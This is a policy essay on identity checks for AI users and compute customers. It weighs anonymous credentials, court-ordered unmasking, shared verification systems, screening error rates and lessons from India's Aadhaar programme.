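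Short expiry dates limit the damage from theft. If a credential lasts 30 days and its holder has to prove who they are to renew it, a thief can use it for a month at most. Expiry dates don't help much against a holder who lends the credential willingly, because the holder can renew it whenever the borrower asks. Regular face checks would catch some lenders, but they would bring back some of the data collection that the credential was supposed to avoid.

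Lost phones create a harder problem. If Marta loses hers and the issuer lets her start again with a new secret, she gets a new tag everywhere, so banned users would soon report lost phones to escape their bans. If the issuer refuses, an honest user could lose all her accounts because of an accident.

Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest keeping the secret in an encrypted backup, which generally works only if the new phone runs the same operating system. Moving to a different operating system would require the old phone to still work. They don't want users to be able to display the secret and copy it down, because someone could then trick or force them into handing it over. Making the secret easier for Marta to move would also make it easier for her to sell.

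If someone learns the secret, renewing the credential isn't enough, because they can calculate Marta's tag for any service and look for it in leaked lists, including lists from years ago. To cancel a stolen credential, an issuer has to know which one belongs to Marta, so it has to keep a record that a more private system would have deleted.

Tags also make a wrongful ban harder to escape. Today, a user banned by mistake can often open another account, but a working tag would prevent this, leaving her dependent on the developer's appeals process. She could at least appeal without giving her name, by producing the same tag again.

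### What the developer can still find out

In the design that Marta used, the issuer and the developer can't identify her by combining their records, because neither has her secret. They could still make a good guess from other information. If the issuer gave out one credential at 10:02 and the developer received a proof at 10:03, the two events probably involve the same person. Narrow questions also make people easier to identify. Very few people could prove that they are Icelandic citizens with doctorates in virology, compared with the hundreds of millions who could prove that they are adults.

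The developer usually has much better evidence than this. If Marta pays by card, it may know her name from the payment. It also sees her internet address and everything she writes. If she pastes in her CV and asks for help with a job application, the CV identifies her despite the anonymous credential. The kind of data Anthropic used to identify individual DeepSeek researchers would presumably identify many ordinary users too.

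A developer could reduce this by accepting prepaid cards and deleting conversations quickly, but it needs to examine usage to find coordinated accounts and dangerous requests. The credential doesn't make Marta's conversation private, but it keeps her passport out of one more database and, if she is careful about what she writes, lets her ask about an illness or a political question without first giving her name.

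### When a court wants a name

Some laws require companies to collect customers' names from the start. Mayrhofer and colleagues exclude know-your-customer checks from their scheme because customers who must disclose their legal identity can't remain anonymous. If a government required AI developers to record their users' names, as banks do, an anonymous tag wouldn't meet the requirement.

A less drastic law might let people stay anonymous unless a court ordered otherwise. Cryptography can support this. When Marta registers, her phone encrypts her passport number with the public key of an independent body, such as a special office attached to a court. The phone also proves in zero knowledge that the encrypted number is the one in her credential, so she can't use somebody else's. The developer stores the encrypted number next to her tag but can't read it. If a judge later orders that she be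 identified, the developer sends the encrypted number to the independent body, which decrypts it and gives her passport number to the investigators.

Unlike an ordinary tag, this would make it possible to identify who lent an account, but the lender may know as little about the buyer as the holder of a mule account does.

If one key can decrypt every user's number, someone who stole it and the developer's records could identify all of them, including people who had registered years earlier. Several bodies could each hold part of the key, so that, for example, three out of five would have to agree before anyone could decrypt a number. Splitting the key protects against a thief or a single corrupt official, but much less so if one government controls all five bodies.

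Governments may also widen the reasons for using such a power. A law written for bioweapons cases could later cover leaks to journalists or insults to officials. India's Supreme Court dealt with a similar risk when it struck down the Aadhaar Act's rule on disclosing records for national security. A developer with users worldwide would also have to decide which countries' courts could unmask which users. Adler and colleagues point out that people need to believe they are anonymous before they will speak freely, and many would stop believing it if they knew their names were stored in encrypted form beside their accounts.

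Investigators could still do a lot without this power. A court can already order a developer to hand over conversations, payment records and internet addresses, which will often reveal a name. If the police can lawfully search a suspect's phone, they could also use it to calculate her tag for that developer and compare it with the account's tag, which would either link her to the account or help clear her. This method affects one suspect at a time instead of putting all users at risk, although a repressive government could also use it on a dissident at a border.

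For ordinary chatbot use, the risks of encrypted names probably outweigh the benefits, because most serious investigations would have other evidence to follow. The case for encrypted names is stronger for tools that could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen. But a developer of those tools has good reasons to ask for the user's name, employer and qualifications before granting access, so it would rarely need a court to reveal the user's identity.

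## Whether one shared verification system could serve AI developers and cloud providers

The tag in Marta's phone would stop her from returning to a developer that had banned her, but not from going to a competitor. If six companies each wanted to check her identity, she would have to go through the process six times. A shared system could solve both problems, but one company's mistake could then lead every company using it to refuse her.

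### Four ways to organise the checks

A central register would be the arrangement closest to Aadhaar. One body would enrol AI users, compare each newcomer's biometrics with everyone else's, and answer requests from companies. Like UIDAI, it would generate a different token for the same user at each company, so it could enforce a ban across companies without letting them compare customer lists. If one developer banned the user it knew as "K7…", the body could tell a second developer to refuse "Q2…" without revealing the user's name. But the body would hold a list of everyone banned by any AI company, along with their biometrics.

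Sam Altman said in April 2025 that about 800 million people used OpenAI's systems, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Enrolling that many people in a shared system would take more than two years at UIDAI's peak rate of a million applications a day. At the 100 rupees UIDAI pays for each enrolment, it would cost 80 billion rupees, or a little under a billion dollars, not counting software. The industry could afford that, but few governments would let another country's agency hold their citizens' fingerprints.

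A state identity service would avoid new enrolment by letting AI companies query the records each government already has, much as India's 2025 rules let approved companies query Aadhaar. Companies wouldn't need to collect pictures of passports, but the government could find out which AI services each person used. A developer with customers in 100 countries might need 100 agreements. It also couldn't trust every government to answer honestly, because a state that wanted access to a restricted model could vouch for any number of invented citizens.

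Under the third arrangement, companies would accept credentials from any issuer on an agreed list, which might include governments, banks and universities. Europe's digital wallets come closest to this. The law firm Freshfields explains that a country can build its own wallet, hire a company to build one, or recognise one that a company built independently. Germany plans to do all three. Public services must accept the wallets from the end of 2026, and some private services must do so a year later, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* by Estonia's information system authority (RIA).

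Companies that want to request data from a wallet must register under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/848* (2025). *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes a way to spare most websites this step. One registered issuer would check the wallet and sign a limited number of tokens for the user's browser without seeing them. The browser would use up one token at each site, and the site would learn only that a trusted issuer had vouched for a person. If a site accepts n issuers, and each gives a person k tokens in a given period, that person can appear there as at most n × k different visitors, or ten with five issuers and two tokens from each.

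Porcelli's token proposal would suit a newspaper trying to keep out bots better than a developer trying to keep out a banned user, because a site can't recognise a visitor who returns with a new token. Porcelli acknowledges that the current wallet design undermines the limit on tokens per user. The issuer counts tokens by pseudonym, and a user can delete one pseudonym and get another. If one issuer on the list gives out tokens dishonestly, the limit also fails at every site that accepts that issuer. The proposal leaves open who would maintain the list.

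The wallets are also at an early stage. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* quotes a report on a test event where fewer than a quarter of member states brought working wallet apps. After a large pilot, the Luxembourg government (2025) concluded that using wallets across borders was "achievable but fragile", and that the system needed rules on liability.

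AI companies now run separate identity checks, but some use the same contractor, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with Persona. Porcelli cites a finding that in US states that require such checks, one provider serves over 60 per cent of the websites that verify visitors. A breach at a shared contractor could therefore expose the customers of many companies, even though those companies can't recognise one another's banned users. In *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, Geudens describes such a breach in Belgium in November 2026. An attacker stole the data of about 1.2 million people in 82 municipalities through one server, which belonged to a company that served the municipalities' recycling centres.

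AI companies have also begun to share information about threats. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement among members of this industry body that covers flaws in models, dangerous capabilities and threats, including "potential threat actors". Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have used the agreement while complying with antitrust law, and that the forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies. Neither document mentions a list of banned users, but one could grow out of this arrangement without any legislature discussing it.

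| | Central register | State identity service | Accredited issuers | Separate checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can companies catch the same person across the industry? | Yes, apart from search errors and fraud at enrolment | Within one country, if the service links its answers | Only if issuers prevent duplicates and companies share bans | No |
| What could a breach expose? | Everyone's biometrics | One country's records and its citizens' use of AI | One issuer's customers | Passport images held by a company or its contractor |
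| What happens after a wrongful refusal? | The person may lose access everywhere | The person may lose access everywhere | The person can try another issuer | The person can try another company |
| Who is covered abroad? | Nobody until the register enrols them | People whose government offers a trusted service | Anyone an accepted issuer serves | Holders of documents the company accepts |
| Cost | Very high at first, then low per check | Low where a good system exists | Moderate, including audits of issuers | Each company pays again |
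| Who answers for errors? | The register's operator | The government | The issuer for the credential, the company for the refusal | Each company, under its own terms |

For individual users, accredited issuers are probably the best of the shared arrangements. A breach affects only part of the population, and a person whom one issuer wrongly rejects can go to another. However, a person who was rightly rejected can do the same. Making issuers compare their records would prevent this, but it would also recreate much of the central register.

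None of the four would help compute providers much, because the providers' main problem is working out who owns a company. Banks have never had a worldwide register of customers for this purpose. Instead, according to Egan and Heim, the Financial Action Task Force publishes 40 recommendations and names countries that fail to apply them, while 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information through the Egmont Group. Each bank still investigates its own customers.

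Compute providers could agree on who counts as a customer's owner, what evidence to collect and when to report a customer. They could also share a confidential file on each large customer, which would save honest companies from answering the same questions for every provider and might reveal a company that had split a project among several. These standards would need enforcement, because in the shell-company experiments some company-formation agents ignored standards that nearly every government had accepted.

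### How many people to check

The number of people a system covers can matter more than who runs it. Suppose a screen catches 99 per cent of bad actors and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and probably generous, since someone with a borrowed account would pass most identity checks. If b is the share of bad actors among the people screened, the share of flagged people who really are bad actors is:

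0.99b ÷ (0.99b + 0.01(1 − b))

If 10,000 of a billion chatbot users are bad actors, their share of users, b, is 0.00001. A screen that catches 99% of bad actors and wrongly flags 1% of other users would catch 9,900 bad actors and flag about 10 million innocent people. About one in 1,000 flagged users would be a bad actor.

The table compares this with two smaller groups, for which the numbers of customers and bad actors are also invented.

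| Who is screened | Number | Bad actors | Bad actors caught | Innocent customers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chatbot users | 1,000,000,000 | 10,000 | 9,900 | About 10,000,000 |
| Applicants for dangerous capabilities | 100,000 | 100 | 99 | About 1,000 |
| Large compute customers | 10,000 | 10 | About 10 | About 100 |

The screen does better in the smaller groups partly because bad actors make up one in 1,000 members rather than one in 100,000. But even if bad actors were just as rare, a smaller group would help because the screen would flag fewer people. If none of the 10,000 compute customers were bad actors, the screen would still flag about 100 of them, few enough for someone to review each one.

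Reviewing the chatbot users at half an hour per case would take about five million hours, or a year's work for roughly 2,800 people. Many reviews would also be careless, because a reviewer who clears 999 people for every one she refuses will tend to clear the next one without looking hard. A compute provider could spend a week on each flagged customer, and all the reviews would take less than a year's work for three people.

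Better technology is unlikely to close this gap. To flag only 100 innocent people out of a billion, the screen would need a false-positive rate of no more than one in ten million. UIDAI's software wrongly flagged about one person in 200 when it searched 220 million records at a setting that caught nearly all duplicates. Repeating the check would also flag more innocent people. If the 1 per cent screen ran every month and its errors were independent, it would flag about 11 per cent of innocent users at least once in a year.

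A developer can do much better by checking only accounts that already look suspicious. Suppose usage patterns pick out 100,000 accounts, including 5,000 of the 10,000 bad actors. The screen then catches 4,950 bad actors and wrongly flags 950 innocent people. The developer catches half as many bad actors as before, but the number of innocent people flagged falls by more than 99.9 per cent. (In practice it might fall by less, because whatever made an honest user look suspicious at first could also confuse the second check.)

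### Applying the proportionality test

The Supreme Court of India judged Aadhaar, a government programme, using a four-part test that covers a law's goal, suitability, necessity and balance. The test doesn't automatically apply to a company's terms of service, but it is a good way to judge a law that would make companies check identities.

A law requiring identity checks for all chatbot users would have a legitimate goal, because governments may reasonably want to prevent serious crime and protect children. The checks would help somewhat, although borrowed accounts and downloadable models would limit their effect. The law would probably fail the necessity test, because developers can already use milder methods.

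Developers can limit identity checks to some users. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's plan to run know-your-customer checks on "users with high output needs". Another option is to estimate users' ages. Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, a Chinese article from June 2026, reports that OpenAI has done this since January, based on how old an account is, when and how its owner uses it, and what age they gave. If the system mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult loses access to some content until they prove their age with a selfie or an ID. Monitoring what users do is intrusive, but most adults never have to show a document.

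A universal identity check would also do more harm than good. Millions of innocent people would face questions or lose access, and everyone would have to identify themselves before asking a chatbot about a pregnancy or a problem with their employer. The check would be easier to defend if an ordinary chatbot could cause a catastrophe, but restricting the dangerous capability would then make more sense.

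The case is much stronger for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that biology needs checks on users because software can't reliably tell whether a newly designed protein is dangerous. Comparing it with known pathogens misses designs unlike anything in nature. The paper proposes that universities, hospitals and company laboratories vouch for their own researchers, while the developer screens outputs and watches for activity that doesn't fit the stated purpose. A flu vaccine researcher could have a good reason to generate something like a viral protein, but the same output would be odd from someone who said they were studying mitochondria.

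The US government uses a similar division of labour for dangerous pathogens. It decides which pathogens to control and who may never handle them, while registered laboratories manage day-to-day access. For cybersecurity, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests that an independent body could accredit experts. That seems better than having each developer judge every applicant, because an accredited expert could use the same approval with several companies, and the body would not gain or lose sales through its decisions.

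Checks can also vary with the danger. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, divide biological tools into four risk levels:

1. Anyone can use the tool without a check.
2. The provider checks an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group.
3. It also confirms the user's identity, for example by video call or government ID, and looks for publications or other signs of scientific work.
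4. It also checks the particular project, perhaps by reading a grant document or calling a colleague.

They would allow easier checks if the developer keeps the tool on its own servers, where it can monitor use, than if users can download it. This is the kind of milder alternative that is relevant to the necessity test. It also helps that a refusal needn't cut someone off completely. Biometric Update reports that members of OpenAI's cybersecurity programme who don't set up the required security key return to the standard level of access and can still use ChatGPT.

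Such a law could still fail the balancing test if it favoured famous institutions. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy are often biased against newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South. A scientist at a small laboratory in Malawi may have no institutional web page and few publications, so a reviewer should be able to accept other evidence. The checks may also fail to stop a well-funded state, which Feldman and colleagues admit could set up a front institution.

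So far, these checks depend mostly on companies' choices. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, finds that nobody has systematically deployed user verification for AI biosecurity. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists the lack of a binding verification regime for model access as a gap for regulators to fill.

Checks on very large compute customers pass the test most easily. They are meant to identify who is building powerful models and to keep restricted organisations from doing so. Hidden owners and smuggled chips make the checks imperfect, but the main alternative, refusing whole countries, restricts far more people. A company that spends $13 million a year on chips can answer questions about its owners. Its directors and shareholders still have privacy rights, but a review affects a few dozen people instead of millions.

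This conclusion depends on a high threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a broader scheme, with checks against global watchlists and mandatory logs that link each use of compute to an identity. That might be reasonable for someone training a leading model. If the government later lowered the threshold to cover a student renting eight chips, the number of people checked would start to resemble the number of chatbot users, and the government would have to justify the checks again.

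### Safeguards from Aadhaar's record

Aadhaar's history suggests six safeguards for a shared system. India adopted versions of most of them eventually, often after the harm had occurred.

| Safeguard | What went wrong without it in India | What a shared AI system would need |
|---|---|---|
| A specific law | UIDAI enrolled people for years before it had a statute, and a department ordered SIM linking by circular | A law that names the services, the checks and the threshold |
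| Short retention | UIDAI could archive its records of people's checks for five years until the Supreme Court stopped it | Quick deletion of documents and query logs |
| A working fallback | Families in Jharkhand went without grain when a fingerprint failed | Another way to prove eligibility, and basic access in the meantime |
| An independent appeal | UIDAI handled complaints about itself, and Jharkhand cancelled ration cards without giving reasons | Reasons for each refusal, and a reviewer outside the company and the issuer |
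| Published error rates | The Supreme Court accepted accuracy claims that UIDAI's own figures contradicted | Regular figures for wrongful refusals, missed duplicates and appeals |
| A bar on other uses | The original Act allowed checks "for any purpose", and copied numbers spread through other databases | Penalties for reuse, and a new law for each new purpose |

A ban has to last longer than the data used to check an identity, so a developer could delete the passport image within days and enforce the ban with only a tag that is useless to other companies. The tag should expire too, except after serious abuse, because otherwise someone banned for a prank at 18 might still be shut out at 40.

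The fallback is the hardest safeguard to keep working. India's rules required one, but the ration dealer who turned away Usha Devi's family didn't provide it. An AI company might promise a human review and then take three months to complete it. Regulators could guard against this by publishing how long appeals take and by automatically restoring ordinary access if the company missed a deadline. Automatic access to a dangerous capability would be too risky, so people applying for it would need a fast decision instead.

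Appeals become more important when companies share their decisions. Feldman and colleagues want developers to share exclusion lists so that someone who misuses one tool can't move to another. They sensibly require a person to review the case before a developer suspends anyone, but leave the details of appeals to each developer. Suppose a developer mistakes a vaccine researcher for an attacker and puts her on the list. If she has to appeal separately to twelve companies that didn't make the original decision, she may never find anyone able to correct it. One successful appeal should remove her name from every company's list.

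Published error rates would have to count people as well as attempts, to avoid the problems that made UIDAI's figures so hard to interpret. Outsiders should also be able to test the system. Koner and colleagues say their paper is the first to give insights into a biometric search of Aadhaar's kind and scale, but it appeared about 17 years after Aadhaar began, and UIDAI staff wrote much of it.

### Reasons not to share anything

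Some critics would reject a shared system even with all six safeguards, because they expect its purpose to expand. There is already some evidence of this. The Frontier Model Forum presented its 2025 agreement mainly as a way to protect public safety and security. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that by April 2026 three of the forum's founders were using it to detect Chinese competitors who were copying their models. Copying is a commercial threat to these companies, though it may well be a security threat too, and the agreement does cover unauthorised access. The companies decided for themselves that copying fell within the agreement's scope.

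OpenAI's checks have spread as well, from organisations using its API in 2025 to some ChatGPT users in 2026. Supporters of checks on compute sometimes see the ability to add new uses as an advantage. Egan and Heim suggest that a scheme built to identify customers could later confirm that they follow safety standards. That might be a good idea, but people who accepted the original scheme wouldn't have agreed to it. A law can forbid new uses, but a later government can repeal it, so not collecting the records in the first place is a more reliable safeguard.

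A shared system would also make it easier to exclude people by nationality. The US government's order of June 2026 ended up cutting off Americans as well as foreigners, and the controls lasted less than three weeks. If every user had carried a credential that proved citizenship, Anthropic could have shut out only foreigners, and there would have been much less pressure to lift the order.

Companies have some reason to resist such exclusions. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary on US policy, points out that current spending on data centres assumes a nearly global market. But a company has less reason to resist if it can exclude foreigners cheaply than if it has to switch off its product. People can also lose access without any order aimed at them. Porcelli's design leaves out residents of countries outside the EU scheme, and a government could stop a citizen from getting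 new tokens by revoking their digital identity.

The loss of anonymity could harm research as well as speech. One expert told Carter and Butchello that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Others said that foreign scientists might find it difficult to use a platform run by the US government. Anonymous credentials would hide a scientist's name, but a project plan could still reveal who wrote it if only one laboratory could have produced it.

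Shared bans would be a particular problem for independent safety researchers, because their work looks like abuse. Someone who tests whether a model will help with a cyberattack has to ask it to help with one. Today, a developer that mistakes this for abuse can close her account, but she can still use other companies' models. If every company enforced the same ban, one developer could stop her from testing any of their models, including the one whose faults she had just reported.
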